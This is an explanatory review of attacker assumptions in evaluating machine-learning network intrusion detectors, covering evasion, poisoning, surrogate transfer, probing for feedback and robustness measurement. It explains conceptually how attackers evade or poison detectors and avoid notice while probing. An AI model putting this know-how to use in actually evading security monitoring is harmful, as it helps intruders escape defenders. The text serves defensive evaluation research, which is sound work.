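# Attacker assumptions in the evaluation of machine learning for intrusion detection

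## Learned intrusion detectors and how an attacker is modelled

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a computer network or a single machine and raises alerts about suspected attacks. A network IDS (NIDS) reads the traffic at some point in the network, often at the router that connects an organisation to the internet. A host IDS reads one machine's records of logins, file changes and the actions of running programs. A security team reviews the alerts, discards the false ones and acts on the rest.

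The earliest network intrusion detectors compared traffic with signatures, patterns that experts wrote by hand for known attacks. Many newer detectors use machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the detection rule from example data, and these can flag attacks that have no signature. But an attacker may be able to alter an attack slightly so that it still works and the detector classifies it as normal. Researchers therefore test learned detectors against deliberately altered attacks. Every such test requires assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change, and these assumptions often determine whether a detector appears to perform well.

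### From packets to alerts

Data crosses a network in packets, small units that each carry an address header and some content. The first network intrusion detection systems inspected the content. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) explains that many later ones stopped because encryption hides the content and reading all of it takes a great deal of computing power. These systems instead use flows, which are summary records of individual network conversations, with details such as duration, packet counts and byte counts. For example, a laptop fetching a web page might exchange forty packets, which the flow record reduces to one line: 1.2 seconds, 12 packets out, 28 packets in, 31,000 bytes received.

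Software then converts each flow into features, the quantities that the detector takes as input. Some features, such as duration, are copied directly from the flow record. Average packet size is calculated by division, and counting the connections that the same machine opened in the last minute requires data from other flows. The trained model maps the features to a score, and the system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. An attacker acts by sending packets, but the model receives only feature values, and many combinations of values correspond to no traffic that anyone could send. The literature calls the domain of real traffic the problem space and the domain of feature values the feature space.

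The two main kinds of learned detector are classifiers and anomaly detectors. A classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal traffic and attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how an organisation might build such a training set, using its own everyday traffic as the normal part and taking the malicious part from synthetic attacks or outside security feeds. An anomaly detector learns from normal activity alone and flags whatever departs from it. It needs no examples of attacks, which helps it detect new ones, but a new backup job can trigger an alert as easily as a break-in. An altered attack must resemble normal traffic to evade an anomaly detector, whereas it can evade a classifier by falling anywhere on the normal side of the boundary between the two classes, possibly in a region where no real traffic ever falls.

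### Why a 1% false-positive rate is heavy

The detection rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that do. On a network with a million flows a day, 20 of them malicious, even a 1% false-positive rate produces about 10,000 false alerts a day. Reading them at one minute each takes 167 hours, which is full-time work for about 20 analysts. Even if the detector catches all 20 malicious flows, only about one alert in 500 is real.

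The proportion of 20 in a million comes from Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, who imagined a small site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Write $I$ for an intrusion and $A$ for an alert. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alert is real:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

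Here $P(I)$ is 0.00002 and $P(\neg I)$ is 0.99998, so the share of alerts that are real depends mainly on the false-positive rate $P(A \mid \neg I)$. Axelsson found that even with a perfect detection rate, the false-positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of alerts to be real. If the detection rate drops to 70% at that false-positive rate, the share of real alerts only falls to about 58%. He called his input probabilities subjective, and they will differ on a present-day network, but the conclusion would change only if attacks made up a far larger part of traffic.

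A detector that raises an alert on every flow is impossible to evade but useless, so a detector's score against altered attacks means little without the false-positive rate at which the researchers obtained it. Low error rates may also conflict directly with resistance to attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, write that security detectors need very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, and that trying to meet these demands together makes the models susceptible to attack.

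### Evasion, poisoning and access to the detector

Evasion means altering an attack so that an already trained detector classifies it as normal activity. For example, if a detector flags malicious software on an office computer because it contacts its controller at fixed intervals, the operator could evade detection by varying the intervals. Poisoning means influencing the data from which a detector learns. If an anomaly detector retrains every week on recent traffic, an intruder can generate odd but harmless traffic for some weeks to widen the range that the detector accepts as normal, then steal data within that range. Vassilev and colleagues list published demonstrations of evasion against network intrusion detection and of poisoning against detectors of traffic anomalies.

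Researchers sort attackers by how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker knows it fully. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives its attacker a neural network's architecture, parameters and gradients. The gradients show how the output responds to a small change in each input, so the attacker can calculate which features to change and in which direction. The paper assumes this access deliberately, though it describes it as highly unrealistic for a NIDS, which outsiders can neither inspect nor query.

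A black-box attacker does not know the detector's inner workings. In *PLAA* (2026), for instance, the attacker knows neither which features the NIDS computes nor the structure and parameters of its model. Some black-box attackers can send trial traffic and learn the verdict, while others get no feedback, so the label covers attackers of very different strength. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) point out that even a black-box attacker must have some idea of which changes could affect the features. In their example, adding code that never executes has no effect on a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs.

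Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access. The attacker may know the features and the type of model, but not the training data or the learned parameters. The attacker can collect traffic from a similar network and use it to train a surrogate model that stands in for the detector. The attacker then prepares an evasion against the surrogate and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the real detector. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tests this kind of attack on a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. The attacker trains the surrogate on similar data without interacting with the forest.

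### Goal, knowledge and capability

An attacker model states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. This three-part division is standard. Biggio, Fumera and Roli apply it to spam filters, biometric checks and network intrusion detection in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), whose framework first appeared in a journal in 2014.

In most work on intrusion detection, the attacker's goal is an integrity violation, in which the attack gets through and the system otherwise runs as usual. An attacker could also target availability, for example by causing so many false alerts that the system blocks legitimate users or analysts stop reading the alerts, or privacy, by extracting confidential information from the model. The attacker's knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback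 on trial inputs. The attacker's capability covers whether they can reach the training data or only the traffic the finished detector examines, how many samples they control, and which features they can change and how far. These changes are limited because some features are correlated, as more packets usually means more bytes, and because the altered attack must still work. Apruzzese and colleagues regroup knowledge and capability into five elements of attacker power.

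*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a full attacker model. Its detector treats machines as the nodes of a graph and their communications as the links. The attacker is outside the network but has already taken over one machine inside it, and aims to avoid detection without weakening the attack. The attacker has limited knowledge, which makes this a grey-box setting. The attacker's capabilities are actions on the network itself, such as adding a node to the graph by contacting an outside device not already in it or by compromising another internal machine.

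*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives a reason for specifying the attacker that is separate from realism. A claim that a defence works is scientific only if an experiment could contradict it, and without a stated attacker the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. It is trivially false because an attacker without limits can always defeat the defence. In intrusion detection, such an attacker could give a malicious flow the same feature values as a harmless one, and any detector that passed the harmless flow would have to pass the malicious one too.

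### Worst-case robustness

With the capability fixed, one can say exactly what it means for a detector to withstand an attacker. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the attacks in a test set. For each attack $x_i$, let the feasible set $F(x_i)$ contain all the altered versions that the assumed attacker is able to produce, including the unaltered original. Let $d(x')$ equal 1 if the detector still raises an alert on version $x'$, and 0 if it does not. The worst-case robustness of the detector is

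$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in F(x_i)} d(x')$$

An attack adds 1 to the sum only if the detector catches every feasible version of it. If any version evades detection, the minimum is 0. The result is the share of attacks with no feasible version that evades the detector.

Image researchers use a similar formula. Carlini and colleagues, and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, find the largest loss that any input within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original can cause, then average it over all inputs. If a missed attack counts as a loss of 1 and a detected one as 0, this average is $1 - R$, with a small ball around each input as the feasible set. Small distances suit images because a slightly changed picture still shows the same thing, but they suit intrusions less well. Carlini and colleagues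 make the same point about malware, where the altered program has to keep its malicious behaviour but need not stay close to the original.

Capability enters the formula through $F$, but knowledge does not appear in it, because the minimum depends only on the detector and the feasible set. Knowledge determines how well the attacker searches for that minimum. Biggio and Roli separate the two in the same way, with an attacker who maximises an objective that depends on knowledge, over a space of possible modifications that capability defines. If an attack has five feasible versions and the detector catches four, an attacker who picks at random is caught four times out of five. An attacker who can read the model's parameters chooses the one it misses, and the attack contributes 0.

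Let $a(x_i)$ be the version that an experiment's search finds. The measured robustness score is the average of $d(a(x_i))$. Since $a(x_i)$ belongs to the feasible set, $d(a(x_i))$ cannot be lower than the minimum over that set. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case robustness $R$, and equals it only when the search misses no evasion that exists. An exhaustive search would give $R$ exactly but is usually impractical. A proof that no feasible version evades detection gives a lower bound, but Carlini and colleagues caution that such proofs usually cover only the specific examples checked, and that most methods in 2019 needed a network designed with the proof in mind.

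A defence's measured score can be far above its true score. Uesato and colleagues retested defences for image classifiers that had done well in their original tests, keeping the same limits on how far each pixel could change but using a better search. Some of these defences had, by accident or design, made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the evasions. The new search estimated the useful direction by trying small random changes and comparing the outputs. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 0% for one defence, from 75% to below 10% for another, and from 36% to below 1% for a third. Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs, hardly changed from its original 47%, a score that had ranked it below both of the defences at 75%.

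Biggio and Roli recount how Šrndić and Laskov built a learned detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files against a nonlinear model, and they supposed that the nonlinearity protected it. Biggio's group then used gradients to search for evasions of nonlinear models. Šrndić and Laskov later adopted that method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. Biggio and Roli had a stake in this story, but the later finding supports their explanation that the first strategy suited linear models, so its failure against a nonlinear one was little evidence of how better-aimed attacks would do.

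The same reasoning qualifies an argument in recent intrusion papers. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* calls its white-box attack on neural networks an upper bound on vulnerability, so that a model which withstands it must also resist weaker attackers. *A No-Defense Defense* argues similarly that success under harsh assumptions can only mean more in practice. Both arguments require the best possible white-box attack, with the feasible set held fixed, and the attack a researcher runs may be weaker. *A No-Defense Defense* runs three attacks, FGSM, BIM and PGD. These are not three independent attempts, because all of them follow gradients, and Carlini and colleagues describe BIM as nearly identical to PGD and say that the fast gradient sign attack, FGSM, was never meant as a strong test.

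Another problem arises when a study compares models but attacks some more strongly than others. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* uses gradients to attack its neural networks but only a surrogate model to attack its random forest. A higher score for the forest could therefore reflect a better model or a weaker attack. Uesato and colleagues report an image model whose accuracy barely changed under a transfer attack, although its true accuracy against a worst-case attacker was 0%.

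### A stronger attacker can reverse the ranking

If one attacker can do everything another can and more, each of the weaker attacker's feasible sets lies inside the stronger attacker's corresponding set. Worst-case robustness is a minimum over the feasible set, so enlarging the set can lower a detector's worst-case robustness or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Carlini and colleagues use this property to check experiments. Attack success should rise as the permitted change grows, and if it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the search. The property holds only for nested sets, so it cannot be used to rank an attacker who can change only timing against one who can change only packet sizes.

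Biggio, Fumera and Roli measured such a decline on spam. They trained eight linear filters, two types with four vocabulary sizes each, on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Their attacker knew each filter fully and could add or disguise up to a set number of words per message. The best choice of words against a linear filter can be computed exactly, so the test used the strongest attack allowed. Without an attack, the two types of filter performed very similarly whatever the vocabulary size, so a designer who looked only at those scores could have picked any of the eight. As the permitted number of words rose, every model's score fell, reaching zero somewhere between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter.

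The ranking of detectors can change even when every score falls. Biggio and Roli draw hypothetical curves for two classifiers in which the one that is more accurate without an attack becomes the worse one as the attack gets stronger. The order can change more than once. The invented numbers below show how many of the same 100 attacks each of two detectors catches, at the same false-positive rate, when the search for evasions is perfect. The strongest attacker may edit any feature up to a fixed limit, and the attacker who alters timing has the same limit, so the feasible sets are nested.

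| Assumed attacker | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|
| Alters nothing | 99 | 92 |
| Alters only its own timing | 60 | 92 |
| Edits any feature | 55 | 10 |

Both columns fall or stay level, as they must. Detector A leads by 7 against the first attacker, trails by 32 against the second, and leads by 45 against the third. A may rely heavily on timing but also use many other features, which would explain why it loses 39 attacks once the attacker controls timing and only 5 more after that. B may not use timing at all, so the second attacker gains nothing against it. If B relies instead on one or two other quantities, it would detect few attacks once the attacker can edit those as well.

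A paper that reports only the first row or only the last row recommends A. This is the wrong detector if the attackers the organisation will face can change only their timing.

An imperfect search for evasions can also produce a wrong ranking. Suppose a researcher tests B against the strongest attacker with a method that finds evasions for only 30 of the 90 attacks that have one. B then scores 70 and wrongly ranks above A, which scores 55, even though each score is a valid upper bound on its detector's robustness.

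## What the attacker knows and can learn by probing the detector

To evade a detector, an attacker must find an altered version of the attack that the detector misses, and information about the detector shortens the search. Some of that information is common knowledge, such as how a NIDS usually works. The attacker has to steal, buy or infer the rest. Apruzzese and colleagues ask how hard each piece of information would be to get on a real network. They assume the attacker already controls at least one machine inside the organisation and wants to stay unnoticed. They divide this attacker's power into five elements: the training data, the feature set, the detection model, feedback from the detector, and the depth of manipulation, meaning whether the attacker alters real traffic or edits feature values directly.

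### How obtainable each element is

An organisation that builds its own detector normally keeps the training data on a machine with strict access rules, or on a network segment that an infected office computer cannot reach. If a vendor trains the detector, the attacker has to break into the vendor. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore consider it not very realistic that an attacker could reliably read or change the training data. But they warn that one break-in at a vendor could expose every customer.

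They rate knowledge of the trained model, the white-box assumption, as unlikely. The model runs on a machine that few devices can contact and only administrators can log in to. An attacker who gained access to that machine would still have to extract the model from the software, and the code of a commercial product may not be accessible. An attacker who controls the detector also has more direct options than evading it.

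The feature set is easier to learn because an attacker can guess part of it. Every NIDS works from packets or summaries of them, so feature sets overlap, and anyone who knows the field will expect duration, packet counts and byte counts. Apruzzese and colleagues describe partial knowledge of the features as realistic, full knowledge as a tough challenge to obtain, and complete ignorance as unlikely. Even stolen training data might not reveal the full list, because an organisation may store raw packets and compute the features only just before training.

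In terms of depth, a real attacker alters the traffic itself, because editing feature values directly would require control of the component that computes them. The ranking therefore places attacks that work only on feature values among the least realistic.

The most realistic attacker in this account alters real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data or the model. Someone of average skill could mount such an attack with few resources. These ratings come from reasoning about how organisations usually install a NIDS, not from records of break-ins. They also depend on who the attacker is, because a dishonest administrator would have much of this knowledge from the start.

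### What published attacks assume

Few published attacks assume that attacker. The journal version of the same work, Apruzzese et al. (2022), lists attacks on NIDS that use machine learning up to March 2021, one scenario per row. The counts below sort its 39 scenarios by what the attacker knows or can query.

| Assumption | 2010–2018 | 2019 | 2020–March 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of features and model | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
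| Full knowledge of the model only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unlimited queries | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Limited queries | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| None of these | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

In 25 of the 39 scenarios, the attacker has either full knowledge of the model or unlimited queries. Only one scenario, a 2019 attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, matches the most realistic profile in all five elements.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that recent work takes more account of real obstacles. The table supports this conclusion for queries, since attackers with a limited number of queries first appear in 2019 and unlimited querying then becomes rare. But full knowledge became more common, rising from 5 of 13 scenarios in 2019 to 9 of 16 in the last period.

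The table also shows why success rates from different papers are hard to compare. In 14 of the 17 scenarios with full knowledge, the researchers did not check that the altered attack remained malicious and had possible feature values, but they did check this in all seven scenarios with unlimited queries. A higher success rate in the full-knowledge scenarios could therefore come from the attacker's better knowledge or from looser limits on what the attacker may change.

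Later reviews don't settle whether practice has changed since 2021. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, list seven white-box and ten black-box attacks from 2019 to 2024. They judge that four of the ten break black-box conditions, one of them by training a surrogate on the target's own dataset. But they assembled the list to motivate a new attack, not through a systematic search, and several entries also appear in the older table. *A No-Defense Defense* and *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* both still used white-box testing in 2026.

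*Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), a review, defines a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the model but can query it and observe the result. Apruzzese and colleagues define the term in much the same way. These definitions are part of the difficulty because they give the attacker feedback by default, which is one of the hardest things to get from a NIDS.

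### Why feedback is scarce

A NIDS sends its alerts to a console that only the security team can read, and sends nothing to the machine that caused them. The attacker may eventually notice that someone has blocked a connection, but this can take a long time. If the attacker sees no block, the traffic may have passed without an alert, an analyst may have dismissed the alert, or nobody may have looked at it yet.

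Probing is also risky, because each query adds suspicious traffic and most organisations have other layers of defence that might notice it. Even simple statistical monitoring can pick up a burst of queries, so a careful attacker spreads them over days or weeks, which takes more effort and leaves more time for discovery. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that to benefit from probing, the attacker must both see the detector's verdicts and avoid discovery.

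An attacker who cannot see the output of a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) has two main ways to learn how it classifies traffic. Some organisations connect the NIDS to a system that blocks malicious traffic automatically, so the attacker can check from an outside machine which connections arrive. This reveals only whether the traffic passed, and the attacker must first find out that such blocking exists and applies to this kind of traffic. The attacker can also buy the same commercial product and test it in a private laboratory, with no limit on queries and no risk of discovery. To do this, the attacker must know which product the target uses, pay for it and build a network that resembles the target's. Even then, the target may have configured its copy differently. Reading the detector's logs or console would also work, but it requires administrator access.

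### What different attackers achieved

Aiken and Scott-Hayward assumed an attacker who knew some of the detectors' features but never saw their decisions. Apruzzese and colleagues report that, by altering the content of raw packets, Aiken and Scott-Hayward reduced the detection rate of several detectors from 99.9% to 70%. The detectors were trained on IDS2017, a recent dataset at the time.

Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who could query a detector of botnets, networks of hijacked machines under remote control. The attacker used a program that learned by trial and error, adding redundant data to the botnet's packets and observing the detector's verdict on each attempt. Almost 80% of the altered samples evaded detection, after only dozens of queries each. The attacker had no fixed query limit, but Apruzzese and colleagues think a few dozen queries would be unlikely to trigger a manual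 investigation. They still rate the scenario as less feasible than Aiken and Scott-Hayward's, because the attacker must see the detector's verdicts.

The two studies used different detectors, datasets and alterations, so the difference between 30% and almost 80% evasion does not measure the value of feedback. Measuring that value would require testing the same alterations against the same detector, once with the verdict visible to the attacker and once without.

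An attacker who can test a detector without limit can learn a great deal about how it works. In 2016 Liang and colleagues studied the filter in Google's Chrome browser that warns users about phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The filter runs on the user's own computer, so anyone could build a page, open it and see whether the browser gave a warning, as often as they liked. The researchers started with no knowledge of the model and could not read the code or influence the training. But they worked out the type of algorithm, its parameters and its most important features, which gave them close to white-box knowledge. They then disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

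Apruzzese and colleagues note that a NIDS usually runs on a dedicated server under the organisation's control, which makes this kind of access much harder. A host IDS that a vendor sells to anyone and that runs on the customer's machine seems closer to the browser filter.

### Watching the detector's side effects

Ennaji and colleagues tried to design an attack that does not use the detector's verdicts. Their target was a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated traffic. The attacker sends slightly altered traffic and measures five side effects: response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. Statistical tests picked out flow duration, total packets, bytes per second and packets per second as the features whose changes seemed to affect these measurements. After the attacker altered those features, the forest's accuracy fell from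 99.25% to 48%, and its recall, the share of attacks it detects, fell from 97% to 44%.

The paper describes these conditions as strictly black-box, but processor and memory use are measured on the detector's own machine, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider out of reach for most attackers. Delays and dropped packets might be visible from elsewhere if traffic has to pass through the detector, but many detectors examine only a copy of the traffic and would not slow it down. It is also unclear how much the probing contributed, since an experienced attacker would probably have guessed those four features without it.

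The results are hard to interpret. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, fell from 97% to 48%. Missing more attacks would alone have lowered it only to about 94%, so the forest must also have raised many more false alerts on harmless traffic, which an attacker who alters only their own traffic cannot cause. The accuracy, precision and recall figures together also imply that attacks made up about one in eight test samples before the alteration and about one in two afterwards, so the accuracy figures before and after are not directly comparable.

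Ennaji and colleagues also tested whether a defender would notice the attack. An anomaly detector called Isolation Forest flagged only 16% of the altered traffic, which they take as evidence that the attack is undetectable. But this detector separated altered from harmless traffic no better than chance, so the result is weak evidence of how a more capable monitor would do.

### Evasions prepared on a surrogate

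An attacker who gets no feedback from the detector can still develop attacks on a surrogate model. These attacks can transfer to the detector because models that learn the same task from similar data often make similar mistakes. Transfer becomes less reliable as the surrogate's data or features diverge from the detector's.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) measured how well attacks transfer to a wide range of detectors. Alatawi trained fifteen detectors on 6.3 million flows, about 18% of them attacks, from NF-UQ-NIDS, a collection that puts several public datasets into one format. One of the detectors, a neural network, was the surrogate. Alatawi used eight published attack methods against it to produce 205,224 altered test samples, and ran these through all fifteen detectors.

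Average recall fell from 87% to 67%. This understates the effect, because the 67% comes from a test that mixed the altered attacks with a slightly larger number of unaltered ones. The sample counts imply that the average detector missed about 56% of the altered attacks. The body of the paper gives the same figure, but the abstract gives 41%.

The same calculation gives very different results for individual detectors. The random forest caught only about 29% of the altered attacks, while a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, caught about 68%. The attacks were prepared on a neural network, yet they evaded the forest more often than the perceptron, the detector most like that network. LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, caught the most, about 75%. But its scores on clean data imply false alerts on about 6% of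 normal flows, compared with about 1% for the forest and the perceptron. Some of LightGBM's lead may come from raising alerts more readily.

The choice of attack method mattered as much as the choice of detector. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool had median success rates between 82% and 88% across the detectors. HopSkipJump averaged 53%, one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 47%, and three other methods did worse. Some methods may have done worse because they look for the smallest change that works, which may cross the surrogate's boundary but not another model's. This cannot fully explain the difference, because DeepFool also looks for the smallest change.

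Alatawi calls the test black-box for every detector except the surrogate. But the surrogate was trained on the same flows and features as its targets, so the attacker effectively has the organisation's training data and complete feature list. Attacks built on a surrogate trained on other traffic would probably transfer less well. The test also altered only feature values, not packets.

Against the same transferred attacks, retraining the models on altered samples lowered the average success rate from 56% to 25%. An ensemble of LightGBM models retrained this way lowered it to 3%, and only ZOO still succeeded, at 27%. Combining the original models without retraining them helped little. The attacks succeeded 55% or 60% of the time when the models voted, depending on the voting rule, and 52% when a further model learned to combine their outputs. Much of the benefit of retraining may come from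 using samples that the same eight methods produced on the same surrogate. A separate classifier could identify which method had produced an altered sample with 97% accuracy, so the methods evidently leave recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned those traces instead of a general resistance to evasion, and an attacker who knew about the defence could avoid leaving them.

### When a failed search looks like robustness

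Uesato and colleagues retested image defences and found that several had looked robust only because an attacker could not use their gradients to work out how to change an image. Researchers call this gradient masking. Ennaji and colleagues nevertheless list it among the techniques for strengthening a model.

It can also happen without any defence. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested random forests and XGBoost, another method that builds trees one after another. They used four security datasets and three attacks that query the model. ZOO estimates gradients. It nudges one feature at a time and measures how the model's loss $L$, the size of its error, responds:

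$$\hat{g}_j = \frac{L(x + \delta e_j) - L(x)}{\delta}$$

Here $e_j$ selects feature $j$ and $\delta$ is the size of the change. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that increase the loss, so it needs no gradient. HopSkipJump uses only the detector's final decision, not its score.

They summarise each test as the model's average accuracy while the permitted change $\varepsilon$ to each feature grows from zero to a maximum:

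$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

The maximum was 0.3 standard deviations. They call the result the Robustness Index, a name Alatawi uses for a different formula. Their index measures accuracy on harmless and malicious samples together, not the share of attacks the model catches.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI under ZOO | RI under Square Attack | RI under HopSkipJump |
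|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| Phishing pages | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
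| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |

On the phishing data, ZOO barely affects XGBoost, while Square Attack reduces its score to 0.362. This is because a tree model's output changes only when an input crosses a threshold. If a tree splits on whether a flow lasts longer than two seconds, changing a flow's duration from 1.600 to 1.601 seconds has no effect. The estimated gradient is zero, and ZOO moves in an essentially random direction. Square Attack makes larger changes, some of which cross a threshold. Rajhans and Khawarev say that a random forest suffers less from this problem because averaging its trees makes the output smoother. A forest's output still changes in steps, so averaging reduces the problem but does not remove it.

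Giving ZOO more queries did not help it against XGBoost on the phishing data, where XGBoost's score stayed at 0.970 as the number of queries per estimate rose from 6 to 48. The forest's score fell over the same range. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost was also stable across five random seeds, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset.

The choice of attack affects which model appears better and whether a defence appears to work. XGBoost beats the forest on all four datasets under ZOO, but the forest leads on three of them under Square Attack, although its lead of 0.022 on NF-ToN-IoT is too small to mean much. When Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost on samples from Square Attack, its phishing score rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under that attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO, so a researcher who ran only ZOO would have concluded that the retraining had weakened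 the model.

These attacks also require different feedback. ZOO and Square Attack need the model's score, while HopSkipJump needs only the verdict. The verdict is all an attacker learns from watching automatic blocking. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost scores 0.438 against Square Attack and 0.894 against HopSkipJump. Not all of this gap comes from the difference in feedback, because the researchers did not match the number of queries and ran HopSkipJump on 120 samples instead of 300. Square Attack used 150 queries per sample. ZOO needed 1,680 on HIKARI-2021 for each size of permitted change, far more than the few dozen that Apruzzese and colleagues consider inconspicuous.

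### Unequal knowledge of the models under comparison

Rajhans and Khawarev also tested a neural network, but only with FGSM and PGD, two white-box attacks that use exact gradients. They argue that such attacks are strictly stronger than any query attack on a model with usable gradients, so the network needs no other test. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* likewise applies its white-box attacks only to neural networks.

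But a white-box attack can fall short even with full knowledge of the model. PGD repeats the FGSM step many times and ought to do at least as much damage, yet on the phishing data the network scored 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to repeated clipping at the limit, but the step size seems a simpler explanation. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, while the limit went up to 0.30, which FGSM can reach in one step. With steps of 0.10, PGD lowered the network's score on UNSW-NB15 from 0.761 to 0.674, below the 0.713 it had under FGSM. The phishing scores of 0.610 for the network and 0.362 for XGBoost therefore don't show that the network is more robust, since Square Attack might have lowered the network's score too.

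Alatawi's experiment has a different imbalance, because the surrogate is one of the fifteen detectors in the ranking and the only one tested on attacks designed against it. It caught only about 18% of the altered attacks, while the multilayer perceptron, another neural network with the same training data and a similar false-positive rate, caught about 68%. The two networks differ in structure, which may account for some of the gap. But the attacker had full knowledge of the surrogate and did not know the perceptron's parameters, and that difference alone could have put the surrogate near the bottom of the ranking. Leaving the surrogate out of the ranking, or using several detectors as the surrogate in turn, would remove the problem.

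A researcher who wants to know which detector best withstands a particular attacker should give that attacker the same features, the same kind of feedback and the same number of queries against every model. To estimate worst-case robustness, the researcher should instead run every applicable attack on each model, with the same limits on what the attacker may change, and take the model's lowest score. These attacks can include a white-box attack on a tree model, even though it has no gradients to follow, because an attacker who has the trees can read their thresholds directly.

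## Which changes to network traffic an attacker can make

A network attacker can change only traffic, but many studies edit the detector's features directly, without constructing packets. Their results apply to real traffic only if some sequence of packets would produce the edited values.

### Three forms of the attacker's problem

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. For a detector with two classes, let $f(x)$ be the score for "malicious" minus the score for "normal", so that a flow with features $x$ evades detection when $f(x)$ is negative. An unconstrained feature-space attack looks for the change $\delta$ to the features that lowers this difference most:

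$$\min_{\delta} \; f(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The size limit $\varepsilon$ comes from image research. Nothing else restricts the edit, so the result may be a flow with half a packet or a negative duration.

A constrained feature-space attack adds a set of rules, $\Omega$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; f(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \models \Omega$$

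The symbol $\models$ means that the change satisfies every rule. One rule might forbid changes to features outside the attacker's control, and another might require the average packet size to equal bytes divided by packets. Pierazzi and colleagues also count a limit on the size of the change as a rule, so their definition covers both kinds of feature-space attack.

A problem-space attack changes the traffic itself. Let $z$ be the original packets and $\varphi$ the software that turns packets into features. The attacker looks for a sequence of transformations $T$, from the set $\mathcal{T}$ of those available:

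$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; f(\varphi(T(z))) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(z) \models \Gamma$$

Here $\Gamma$ stands for four constraints, which Pierazzi and colleagues drew from attacks on images, text, documents and software.

- Available transformations: the operations the attacker can carry out. Someone who controls an infected office computer can delay its packets or send more of them, but cannot delete what a server sends back.
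- Preserved semantics: the altered attack must still do its job. A port scan, for example, has to find the same open ports. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this constraint through a list of tests. An attack that passes may still have lost something the tests don't measure.
- Plausibility: a person who inspects the result should take it for an ordinary example of its kind. This usually requires human judgement.
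- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive whatever filtering happens before the detector sees it. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on Android malware that added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions. The malware still worked, but a tool that strips out unused permissions would undo the evasion.

### Delaying the packets of one flow

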